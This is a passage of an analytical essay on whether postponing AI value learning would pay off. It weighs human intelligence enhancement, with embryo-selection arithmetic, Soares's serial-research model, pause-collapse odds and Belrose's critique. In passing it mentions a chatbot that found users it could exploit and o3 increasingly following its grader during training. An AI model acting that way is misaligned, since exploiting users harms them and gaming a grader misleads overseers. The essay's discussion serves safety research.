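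Steam engineers also had the advantage of being able to examine exploded boilers and build better ones. A value learner that helps one person order drinks can be improved in the same way, but Dai worries about one that makes permanent decisions for everybody, where this kind of trial and error isn't possible. The dispute therefore depends a good deal on how much power the value learner will have and whether people can reverse its decisions. An assistant that acts only on instructions, and leaves philosophical questions to its users, needs less theory than a system that aims at coherent extrapolated volition.

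Developers could also try to make the unsolved questions matter less by listing the main positions on what values are and checking that a design gives an acceptable result under each. For example, a design that keeps important decisions reversible looks sensible whether moral questions have objective answers or answers that depend on people's attitudes. Some of these questions may also have no answer to discover, so that people have to decide them. In that case, waiting for a theory would be a mistake, and it would be better to agree on a fair procedure for deciding.

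### How anyone would know that the theory is finished

A computer can check that a conclusion follows from a definition of "preference", but it has no comparable way to check that the definition captures what people mean by the word. Mathematicians have sometimes dealt with this problem well. In the 1930s Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others gave very different definitions of what it means to compute something by following rules. The definitions turned out to cover the same functions, which persuaded almost everybody that they had captured the informal idea, though no one could prove it.

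Definitions of rational choice have not converged like this. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied a pair of gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of rationality, participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann cite this as evidence that judgements about rationality depend on who is judging and what they have just heard. A theory of preference built on such judgements could be internally consistent and still reflect only what one group happened to think at the time.

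AI has sped up the mathematical half of the work. In 2026, AI agents took only weeks to write formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups. Someone proposing normative assumptions may soon be able to learn within days whether they determine a unique reward function, whether they contradict each other, and how much the answer changes if one of them is slightly wrong. This helps with concepts as well as proofs, since people often discover that a definition is bad by seeing what follows from it.

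But Fermat's Last Theorem had an exact statement from the beginning, and nobody had to ask whether it was the right thing to prove. Mathematicians can also judge a new definition by whether it helps them prove theorems they already care about. A definition of preference could lead to many elegant theorems and still misdescribe the tea drinker. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* (an interview with Dai) discusses whether AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag behind their ability in mathematics, science and programming, and the 2026 proofs don't settle that question.

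Handing the philosophy to AI systems may also conflict with keeping them aligned. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that we should currently be confused or uncertain about the nature of values, because the arguments for every proposed theory are flawed or inconclusive. Its author is therefore less hopeful that an AI system can be both highly competent at philosophy and aligned with people. Developers who train a system to produce philosophy that people find convincing are also optimising for approval again.

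An exit condition for theory should therefore require less than a finished theory, and outsiders should be able to test whether it has been met. Researchers would write down every normative assumption, prove what it allows them to infer from behaviour, and prove how large an error in it would reverse the inferred preference. In the tea example, with β = 1, the inferred preference reverses when h, the pull of the front position, exceeds 1.39, so anyone who relies on that inference needs evidence that h is lower.

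The definitions need a different test. Several groups with different philosophical views and cultural backgrounds would each define preference without consulting the others. They would then apply their definitions to cases that another group had kept secret, including habits, addictions and changes of taste. Close agreement would be some evidence that they were defining the same idea, as it was for computation. Where they disagreed, the value learner would have to leave the decision to people. If they disagreed about most cases, the theory would not be ready even for a modest assistant.

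To judge the theory of training, developers could require forecasts. Before each of a series of training runs, researchers would publish which traits they expected to become more common and by how much, and others would measure the results. The runs should include models as different as o3 and Olmo 3. This work can start before value learning resumes, because a program can do the grading, but researchers would then need to repeat the forecasts on weak value learners, which people grade.

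## Judging whether human enhancement is near enough to wait for

Every test proposed so far relies on human judgement. People have to decide whether a definition of preference is right, or whether a specification permits something unacceptable, and they can get this wrong however good their tools are. Human enhancement is an attempt to make people better at these judgements.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

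Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for human enhancement on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the alignment problem can be solved, but that today's researchers could not tell a real solution from a convincing but false one. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the site, compares these researchers to alchemists, who believed they were learning to turn lead into gold. Knowing how to do this should feel different from only seeming to know, yet the alchemists were reliably fooled. Scientists usually survive such errors because experiments eventually correct them. A mistake in aligning a superintelligence might kill everyone, so researchers would have to be right with much less help from experiment. Einstein came close to this with general relativity, which he worked out from very little evidence.

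Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann could do it regularly. Such people might notice when they were rationalising, and might stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work when they don't. They would still make mistakes but would not be systematically overconfident in unfamiliar fields.

This could make a large difference. If the reviewers in the transit example approved 5% of the bad designs instead of 50%, the probability that an approved design is good would rise from 0.17 to 0.67, even if the system producing the designs stayed the same.

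Yudkowsky and Soares argue against asking an AI system to solve alignment instead, because a system able to do so would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. Enhanced people, by contrast, would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else, so they would start with human motives. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that smarter people might help even if they never solved alignment. They might design better treaties and institutions, and if they sped up science and medicine, there would be less reason to rush towards superhuman AI.

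Supporters of the plan acknowledge that it requires a large number of enhanced researchers, who would need years or decades to work on the problem. The researchers could not finish before companies built unaligned superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares want those companies shut down first. They are also very uncertain whether enhancement would work, and recommend it as one of several approaches.

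### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants to get a polygenic score, a prediction of some trait. The parents then choose which embryo to transfer, without any gene editing. The American company Nucleus Genomics has offered to compare embryos this way since June 2025. Its predictions cover height, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026).

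The expected gain is easy to calculate. Suppose a score explains 10% of the variance in IQ among unrelated people. Its correlation with IQ is then √0.10, or about 0.32. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so people whose scores differ by one standard deviation differ by 4.7 IQ points on average. Siblings' scores have only half the variance of strangers' scores, which is why the formula divides by 2. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The embryo with the best score should therefore exceed the average sibling by

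15 × √(0.10/2) × 1.54 ≈ 5.2 points.

If that embryo does not lead to a birth and the parents use the second-best, the expected gain falls to about 3.4.

This assumes that a difference in scores predicts as much between siblings as between strangers, which it often doesn't. A score can include variants that happen to be common in well-off families, whose children may do well for social reasons. That part of the score doesn't help in choosing among embryos that would all grow up in the same family. If the score's effect were 40% weaker within families, the gain would be 3.1 points instead of 5.2. According to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence*, scores explain up to 11% of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people, but cognitive and educational traits show the strongest evidence of these family-level effects.

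Published estimates of the IQ gain from selecting among ten embryos differ mainly in the assumed accuracy of the polygenic score. Gwern's *Embryo selection* gives a gain of about 3 points with the best score available in 2016 and an upper bound of 9. A more critical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, puts the upper bound at 6. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports Nucleus's figure.

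| Estimate | Variance explained | Gain over the average sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Gwern, best score of 2016 | About 3%, working back from the gain | About 3 points |
| The example above | 10% | 5.2 points |
| Critical essay, best possible score | 14%, within families | 6 points |
| Nucleus's own model | About 19%, within families | 7.2 points |
| Gwern, upper bound | 33% | 9 points |

Nucleus also reports a gain of 14.3 points, but this is the gap between the best and worst of the ten embryos, which is twice the best embryo's gain over the average one. Its model explains more variance than the critical essay described as possible. Part of that difference may come from how researchers account for noise in the tests. If only 60% of the variance in a short test reflects stable ability, a score that explains 12% of the variance in test results explains 20% of the variance in ability.

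Nobody has confirmed any of these gains in children born after selection. Nucleus tested its predictions on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in a British research database, and such scores usually work less well for people of other ancestries. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body, concluded that Nucleus's evidence did not show that the company could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* notes that fertility clinics do not offer polygenic screening as standard care and that professional societies have warned it is not ready.

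More embryos would not help much. With the 10% score, the expected gain rises from 5.2 points for ten embryos to 6.3 for twenty and 10.9 for a thousand. Even ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number for IVF.

A gain of 5 points could still matter across many births. Among 100,000 children with an average IQ of 100, about 3 would score above 160. If selection raised the average to 105, about 12 would. But this would only produce more people at a level that already exists, and Yudkowsky and Soares want people beyond that level. Supporters hope to produce such people through iterated embryo selection. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, create new embryos from them, and select again, repeating this for several generations in the laboratory. This would require making healthy human eggs and sperm from stem cells.

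Some expectations for human enhancement go far beyond the evidence. A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* writes that the human gene pool contains enough variation for a person with a predicted IQ of around 1700. That number comes from adding up genetic effects measured in ordinary people, and there is no reason to expect the sum to hold so far beyond the IQ of anyone who has ever lived.

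The larger problem is time. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* dates the announcement of the first baby born after polygenic selection to 2021, so that child will be about 25 in the mid-2040s. The first children of Nucleus's customers could reach that age around 2051. If they then needed ten years of research, which is near the low end of what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, they would find a solution after 2060.

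### Editing embryos

Editing could in principle give an embryo more favourable variants than either parent has. The first widely used method, CRISPR, cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break. Human embryos are bad at this repair and can lose large parts of chromosomes. Base editors are less damaging because they change a single DNA letter without cutting both strands.

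In 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University used base editors on human embryos not meant for pregnancy. They targeted one gene involved in cholesterol and two involved in haemoglobin. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) reports that in some experiments the edit reached every cell and development looked normal. In other embryos, the editor made further changes as cells divided, leaving cells with different genomes. High levels of the genetic instructions for some editors stopped development. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* reports that the team's preliminary paper found no large deletions, but the version published in *Nature* in September found some, though fewer than CRISPR causes. Egli concluded that clinics cannot currently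 use the technique safely.

Enhancing intelligence would be much harder than this. Zimmer (2026) reports that the team sometimes altered both of its targets, the cholesterol gene and the haemoglobin genes, in the same embryo. IQ is affected by thousands of variants, most with tiny effects. If a typical edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 10 points would take 50 successful edits. If each edit also had an independent 1% chance of causing serious damage, about 40% of embryos would be seriously damaged (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). These figures are illustrative, but a risk that might be acceptable for correcting one fatal disease gene becomes unacceptable when repeated over dozens of edits.

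Gene editing also requires better genetic knowledge than embryo selection does. A score for selecting embryos can use a variant with no effect of its own as a marker if people usually inherit it with one that affects the trait. Editing the marker would do nothing, so scientists would have to know which variants cause the difference.

Current work on embryo editing is mostly about disease. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to show that repairing disease genes is worth the risk. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) considers changing many variants at once, also in connection with disease. Even Herasight, which sells embryo screening, expects a delay. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Anomaly, speaking for the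 company, says that editing many sites at once "may be quite a few years away". If clinics could do it safely by 2035, which seems optimistic, the first people enhanced this way would begin research around 2060.

### Adults, implants and emulations

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. In a 2023 analysis on the If Anyone Builds It reading list, Denecke and Korpan argue that adults might be able to edit genes in their own brains and become significantly more intelligent. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby's rare metabolic disease with a base editor made for that child's mutation. It corrected one DNA letter in the liver, which readily takes up injected particles. An enhancement would have to get many edits across the blood-brain barrier and into billions of cells. Some of the variants probably act while the brain is developing, so changing them in an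 adult might achieve little. Safety trials on healthy volunteers could easily take ten years, so the late 2030s is about the earliest useful date even if someone solved the delivery problem soon.

Brain-computer interfaces record or stimulate the activity of neurons, usually through implanted electrodes. They have helped people with paralysis considerably. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported an implant that turned a paralysed man's attempts to speak into text with about 97% accuracy. This restores communication, but a faster connection to a computer would not by itself help a researcher notice a bad argument. If Anyone Builds It recommends a piece on this route, which it describes as speculation about how interfaces "might possibly enhance problem-solving ability". Until someone shows that an implant can improve a healthy person's reasoning, there is no sensible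 way to estimate when this route might work.

Whole brain emulation means running a particular brain as software from a detailed scan. It could increase speed as well as ability, so it is the only route that might also shorten the work after enhancement. At ten times human speed, an emulation could do ten years of research in one. Emulation would not automatically improve judgement, because a fast copy of a researcher would have the same blind spots as the original.

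Scientists are far from being able to scan a human brain in this way. They published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986 and that of a fruit fly's roughly 140,000 in 2024. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fruit fly's. If the number of neurons mapped kept multiplying at the average rate between those two results, it would reach human scale shortly after 2100. AI could speed this up a great deal, though whether a system that does not model people could safely help is a separate question. An emulation also requires more than a wiring map, which leaves out much of what determines how neurons respond. By 2025, almost forty years after mapping the roundworm, researchers still had no complete working emulation of it.

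### Whether smarter people would know when they are wrong

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) makes the general case for human intelligence amplification (HIA) with a "reversal test". Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of human extinction, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

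The first step is open to doubt because more intelligent people might be quicker to build dangerous AI that less intelligent people might never have built. The argument therefore works better during a halt in AI development, which Yudkowsky and Soares also require. It also concerns only the direction of the effect, not its size, so it gives no reason to think an extra 5 points, or even 50, would let researchers recognise a correct solution to alignment.

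Their argument depends on the ability to know when one is wrong, which IQ tests do not measure directly. In experiments with university students published in 2012, the psychologists Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people with higher cognitive ability were no better, and if anything slightly worse, at recognising their own biases. More favourable evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, where people who scored higher on intelligence tests tended to make more accurate forecasts. But about an hour of training in probability and common errors also improved accuracy.

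The history of science is also mixed. Isaac Newton, among the most able people who ever lived, spent years on alchemy. Einstein worked for about three decades on a unified theory of physics without success. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that they want people a step or two beyond Einstein, and that Einstein's level of insight is rare even among the best scientists. These counterexamples would then not refute the claim, but no existing person could provide direct evidence for it either, and testing it would require enhancing people first.

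### Motives and control

The claim that enhanced people would keep ordinary human motives is most convincing for embryo selection, because the same parents could have had the chosen child by chance, and a higher polygenic score does not give the child a new kind of mind. The claim is less convincing for heavy editing or implants, and least convincing for emulations, which their operators could alter, copy or run for subjective centuries. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly limit their claim to modestly smarter people, enhanced slowly, who would never have to stay sane while growing into something millions of times larger.

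Ordinary human motives include ambition, cruelty and loyalty to one's own side, so being human is not a sufficient qualification. *If Anyone Builds It* answers that some very intelligent people are also very altruistic, and that people have some ability to tell the kind from the somewhat sociopathic. A project could use that ability to choose adults for treatment. It could not use it to choose embryos, but it could later recruit from the adults those embryos become.

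Yudkowsky and Soares trust enhanced people more than AI systems to do research because people begin with human values, while AI systems have to be given them, and how to do that is unsolved. But enhanced people would be harder to oversee. Developers can monitor, copy and reset an AI system, whereas an enhanced person has rights that limit how far others may test or restrain them. An enhanced person may also decide that unenhanced people's wishes deserve less weight.

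It also matters who would be enhanced. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it is reasonable to fear a "power grab", but they think the danger is manageable if the participants are visibly altruistic from the start and work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives. In today's market, by contrast, parents choose which embryo to transfer and pay to do so. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) points out that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Their children will not have agreed to work on alignment and may have no interest in it. A government that ran its own programme would have a strong claim on the loyalty of the people it produced. The problem is worse with emulations, because whoever owns the computer can switch the person off.

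Going slowly makes most of these dangers easier to handle, because others have time to see how the first enhanced people behave. But it also adds years to a wait that already depends on how fast children grow up.

### Testing the judges

An exit condition should require a measured improvement in judgement rather than a particular IQ, because IQ is not the ability that matters. For example, independent examiners would collect technical proposals from several fields, some sound and some with serious unpublished flaws that took specialists a long time to find. The candidates would say which proposals they accept and how confident they are. Accepting none of 59 flawed proposals would give 95% confidence that they wrongly approve fewer than 5% of such proposals, the rate that brought the transit example to 0.67. As in the test of interpretability tools, they would also have to accept all of 29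 sound proposals, so that they could not pass by rejecting everything.

Even this may be too lenient. In the transit example, 10% of the designs were good. If only 1% of proposed solutions to alignment are right, and judges approve 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, about 85% of the solutions they approve will be wrong. For two-thirds of their approvals to be right, they would have to approve fewer than 1 in 200 of the wrong ones. Examiners would have to test the judges on about 600 flawed proposals to confirm a rate that low, and none of these would be a real case of aligning a superintelligence, because no such case exists.

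Motives and control need separate conditions. Adults should record their views on important moral and political questions before enhancement, so that others can ask them to explain any large change. People enhanced before birth have no earlier views to compare, so evidence of their motives would have to come from many years of conduct. The enhanced people who serve as judges should come from several programmes under different governments or institutions, and people without enhancements should keep the power to refuse their recommendations.

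Unenhanced people should be allowed to take the same test. If a team of them passed with training, better tools and enough time, there would be no reason to wait until the 2050s for enhanced people. If the terms of the postponement require enhancement itself, as Yudkowsky's view of coherent extrapolated volition seems to, the wait will probably last several decades.

Unlike interpretability, formal verification and theory, enhancement doesn't change the method of value learning. A system that learns from the approval of brilliant people still learns what those people approve of. They may be harder to mislead, but a sufficiently capable system could find the errors they still make, just as Williams and colleagues' chatbot found users it could exploit. Enhanced judges are also harder for everyone else to check. A mathematician can check a proof with a second program, but people who couldn't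 have found a flaw themselves will often have to trust the judges that there isn't one.

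## Estimating whether time will produce the tools

Waiting helps some kinds of research more than others. Some work goes faster when more people join, some needs a certain amount of serial time (calendar time that must pass however many people take part), and some cannot begin until researchers have a more capable AI system to study. Estimating what a wait will yield requires estimating how much of the remaining work on each tool is of each kind.

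### Soares's model

In 2022 Soares illustrated serial time with a deliberately simple model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 consist of 180 separate pieces that each take one person five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take one person 25 years, and hiring more people can't speed these up.

Researchers can work on the four long pieces at the same time, so the whole project needs 25 years. A team of 40 could finish in that time, with four people working on the long pieces while the other 36 each completed five short pieces in a row. If the project had only 24 years, 40,000 people could finish all the short pieces in the first five years, but each long piece would still be a year from completion at the end.

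More generally, N people need at least

max(W/N, L)

years, where W is the total work in person-years and L is the length of the longest piece that nobody can divide. With W = 1,000 and L = 25, ten people need at least 100 years, and hiring helps them a great deal. Beyond 40 people, only more time helps.

Soares used the model to criticise research that advances both alignment and AI in general. If AGI is 26 years away, work that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of short pieces. In the model, some extra years of postponement are worth much more than others. With enough people, extending the wait from 5 years to 24 completes nothing new, but the 25th year completes everything. Real research is less abrupt, since a half-finished theory can still prevent some mistakes, but a wait that is slightly too short may achieve much less than its length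 suggests.

### The chance that the wait lasts

A planned wait of 25 years may also end early. If it has the same chance p of ending each year, it lasts at least n years with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 25 years | Lasts 35 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 7% | 3% |
| 2% | 90% | 60% | 49% |
| 0.4% | 98% | 90% | 87% |

With a 10% yearly risk, the wait lasts ten years on average. That is plenty of time for the short pieces in Soares's model, but the long ones will almost certainly remain unfinished. The last column is roughly the time it would take for embryo selection to produce adult researchers and for them to work for ten years.

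Theory may need more or less than 25 years, and this uncertainty matters most when the wait is likely to be cut short. Suppose theory is equally likely to need 10, 25 or 40 years. If the wait has a 10% risk of being cut short each year, the chance of finishing rises from 7% to 15%, mostly because ten years might be enough. With a 2% yearly risk, the chance barely changes, from 60% to 62%. Someone who expects the wait to be cut short is therefore relying mainly on the research taking less time than expected.

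### Why theory may be slow

Soares expects theory to need the most serial time because it lacks the right concepts. Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry seem to have required somebody to spend years rethinking the basic ideas. Soares also thinks fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas. The next generation learns enough from the old framework to see its faults and is young enough to look for a new one. If alignment theory has to go through this three times, five years will not be enough, however large the field becomes, and Soares considers even 25 years fast. Examining the behaviour of existing AI systems needs less serial time because many people can do it at once.

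Yudkowsky (2013) made an earlier version of the argument in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* "FAI" is Friendly AI, meaning AI that reliably does what is good for people. Yudkowsky expected work on it to be "mathier and more insight-based", and so harder to divide among many people, whereas developers could assemble an unfriendly system from many separately invented parts. Slower economic growth would then help, because it would delay the unfriendly system more than the friendly one. In the discussion, Yudkowsky put the odds that Friendly AI contains such hard-to-divide problems at between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, which leaves a chance of roughly 20 to 33 percent that it does not.

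One reader replied that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that looks serial, and have helped mathematicians explore new areas quickly. Another said semiconductor research is so well funded that it has probably used up the gains from hiring more people, while safety research has not. This fits Soares's formula, in which the long pieces of work do not matter until a field has enough people to do the short ones. Christiano also appears to doubt that safety research is harder to divide than other AI research, according to a reply to the 2020 question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*

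Commenters on Soares's model raised a different objection, that its examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which are unusually serial, while engineering often speeds up dramatically in wartime. A defender of Soares answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem because nobody knows how to solve it even in principle, and that large teams would become useful once somebody did.

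Another objection is that nobody knows in advance which work is serial, so nobody knows which work to protect. The results of easily divided research may change the answer. For example, several teams recently measured what individual neurons do, and their results led researchers to reconsider a concept that had guided interpretability for years. If funders supported only slow theoretical work during the wait, theorists might miss the observations that show them which concepts to replace.

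### Whether alignment researchers stack

Soares later added that alignment researchers "don't seem to me to 'stack'", meaning that four times as many good researchers do not finish the job in a quarter of the time. People with the vision to lead research tend to start new directions. For instance, Yudkowsky and Christiano do not speed up each other's programmes, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth does not speed up either of theirs. Assistants and administrative support might make one such person twice as fast. If every direction took 30 years to succeed, adding more directions would not make the first success come sooner.

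That conclusion depends on every direction taking the same time. A commenter suggested treating the times as random, with an average of 30 years and no minimum. Ten independent directions would then produce their first success after three years on average. The truth is probably in between. If each direction needs at least ten years plus a random period averaging 20, the first success among ten directions comes after an average of 10 + 20/10 = 12 years. With a hundred directions, the average is still just over ten years.

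Many directions may also fail, which is another reason to try several. If each has a 20% chance of ever working, and they fail independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will work. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, reached a similar conclusion about US Air Force projects. Running competing projects may be most efficient in the early, cheap stages, and the case for it is clearest when the advance sought is large. Alignment theory fits that description well. Soares's observation is therefore a weaker reason for pessimism than it first appears, unless all the directions share a mistake.

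There may soon be many more people to try them. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a discussion from September 2026, describes senior mathematicians leaving for AI companies and others wondering what to do now that AI can prove major theorems. Directing mathematicians to alignment theory is difficult. tsvibt, who also argues for human intelligence amplification, doubts that anyone can "feasibly point people at the parts of the problem that matter". Another participant thinks many of the problems are either badly defined or too hard. A third has just released more than 100 pages of open problems for mathematicians, generated by AI models and sorted into eight research agendas. If mathematicians make progress on these but alignment theorists do not find the results useful, that would support tsvibt's doubt.

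### What AI workers would change

AI systems could provide far more researchers than any hiring programme. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, asks how much this would speed up research. Doing the same research twice is almost worthless, so extra workers help only if somebody can divide the work among them and combine the results. The methods available for doing this at any given time limit how many workers are useful. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times.

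Two limits apply to AI research in particular. Some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, and more computers allow more experiments at once without making any single experiment shorter. Workers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's work. This should be much easier for AI workers than for people, because they can share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain when AI workers replace human researchers, followed by slower progress if coordination methods do not keep up.

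The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how large that gain can be. Anthropic reports that on the fifth day, the agents' plan allowed another one to three weeks to finish a major component, and they finished it that evening. They had estimated that another step would take months, but completed it within the project's eleven days. But they were following a proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995, after spending a year repairing a gap in the first version. According to The Next Web, Buzzard thinks the formal proof reveals nothing new about mathematics itself.

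Anthropic contrasts the Fermat project with recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, because the Riemann work produced new mathematics. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found that AI had probably sped up mathematical discovery. Submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas in under a year, though the value of the extra work was hard to measure. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a deep new idea needs decades of human thought. Alignment theory could still advance more slowly than mathematics, since nobody has stated exactly what it should prove.

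In Soares's model, the number of AI workers affects the short pieces of work, while the long ones depend on how fast and able those workers are. Suppose AI workers think ten times as fast as people, but 5 of the 25 years go to work they cannot accelerate, such as following people to see how their preferences change. The other 20 years would shrink to two, making the total seven. If the wait had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting long enough would rise from 7% to 48%. The work that AI cannot accelerate would take five of the seven years, so it would be the first thing to estimate.

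AI workers are less useful for exploring many directions at once if they all think alike. Trammell notes that copies of a model have highly correlated biases, and suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Trammell thinks future training could make AI workers more diverse than human ones. Trammell also considers it important to know how many AI workers can usefully work together, and says researchers have barely studied this. One way to measure it is to give larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time. Anyone planning to wait could run this experiment on problems from each of the four tools before deciding how long to wait.

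### Work that needs stronger AI systems

All of this assumes that researchers can do the work during the wait. In 2023 Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a general halt to AI development would prevent much of it. Complex systems rarely work the first time, so engineers have to observe how they behave and correct them. A halt would have left safety researchers testing ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought they could already align quite well. Belrose also pointed to the poor record of alignment research before capable language models existed, and argued that alignment is almost inseparable from work that makes AI more capable.

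If Belrose is right, more time cannot make up for missing systems. If even one of the 180 short pieces in Soares's model required a system prohibited during the wait, the project would never be finished.

The o3 experiments support Belrose on hidden aims. The tendency to follow the grader grew over successive stages of training, so researchers who had only the earliest version would have had much less to study. But researchers can still learn a lot from older models, and are using GPT-2, released in 2019, to work out how to trace circuits. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, accepts the AI companies' argument that they have to build better systems to learn how to align them, but objects that this also leads to much more capable systems that nobody has aligned.

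Belrose argued against halting all advanced AI, but a human-model-free phase would halt only AI that models humans. Science systems could keep improving, and researchers could study their internals, their aims and how training changes them. AI provers could keep getting better at formal verification. Researchers can study agent foundations and the biology of human enhancement without a frontier system, though AI could speed up both. Belrose's argument therefore applies only weakly to these kinds of work.

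It applies fully to tests of whether a system uses its knowledge of people to serve or manipulate them, and to theories of how a trained system infers what people want, because both need systems that model people. The exemption for science systems is also smaller than it seems. Today's most capable systems are language models trained on human writing and human ratings, so a strict postponement would stop the development of nearly all of them. Interpretability methods that describe a model's activations in words would then have to rely on the language models that existed when the wait began, which is close to the situation Belrose described.

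Belrose also raised a problem with how a halt ends. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate it grows 16-fold in ten years and about 1,000-fold in 25. If value learning resumed all at once after a long wait, the first value learners could be far stronger than any system on which researchers had tested their tools. A human-model-free phase might make this worse than a general halt would, because training methods would also improve. The terms of the wait should therefore limit the size of the first value learners as well as set when developers may build them.

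### Who would pay for the work

Research also needs money throughout the wait. Nielsen argues that markets fund safety when customers bear an immediate and obvious risk. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets provide much less safety when the harm is distant, hard to measure or spread over many people.

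AI companies currently want interpretability tools because they need to find out why their products misbehave. A strict postponement would remove many of those products, because training a chatbot on users' ratings is value learning. Companies would still want to inspect science systems but would have less reason to pay for tools that detect manipulation. Governments or donors would have to fund those tools years before anyone could use them on a new product.

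Formal verification has more secure funding. Companies want software without security holes whether or not value learning continues. Investors are also backing provers, including Axiom's. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that five leading journals have accepted that prover's proofs. Anthropic offers grants that could pay for formalising major theorems. None of these funders has an obvious reason to pay for a specification of what is good for a city's residents.

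Theory depends more on donors and public agencies such as ARIA. *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment* (2026) finds little current work that is unarguably a direct attempt to align superintelligent AI. Companies might fund some theory, probably the parts that improve their models. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* warns that a science of how AI systems work would probably make AI more powerful long before it solved alignment. Commercial funding during a wait could therefore make the eventual value learners more capable without making them much easier to align.

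Parents already pay for embryo selection, but a programme to produce alignment researchers would need a funder willing to wait decades for the first results.

The table gives rough judgements based on these arguments, since nobody has measured the serial share of any of the four tools.

| Tool | Serial share | Dependence on frontier systems | Who would pay during a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Low for examining models, higher for finding the right concepts | High, and tests for manipulation need systems that model people | AI companies for inspecting science systems, governments and donors for detecting manipulation |
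| Formal verification | Low for proofs, high for specifications about people | Needs strong AI provers but few value learners to study | Software companies and investors for proofs, public agencies for specifications about people |
| Theory | High for defining preferences, lower for predicting the effects of training | Low for defining preferences, high for predicting the effects of training | Donors and public agencies, with companies funding what improves their models |
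| Human enhancement | Very high, because children have to grow up and safety trials take years | Low, though AI could speed up the biology | Parents and investors for embryo selection, probably governments or donors for a research programme |

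## Checking the estimate against past waits

Nobody has postponed value learning before, so checking these estimates requires other cases. The closest are the years when alignment researchers had no capable AI systems to study, the years since, and three occasions when biologists held back from a technique until they knew more about its dangers.

### Alignment research before GPT-3

*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) treats the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020 as an accidental test of a pause. In Belrose's account, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. Belrose thinks this achieved very little and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas, such as the view that advanced AI would rigidly maximise a fixed goal. Belrose expects that plausible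 but false ideas would become orthodox again in another pause because no experiment could refute them.

Part of Belrose's evidence is that MIRI has admitted its efforts "utterly failed". The admission in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) is narrower and concerns a programme, begun in 2017, to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than today's trained networks. In late 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress", though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Outsiders can't easily tell either, because MIRI kept most of this research private.

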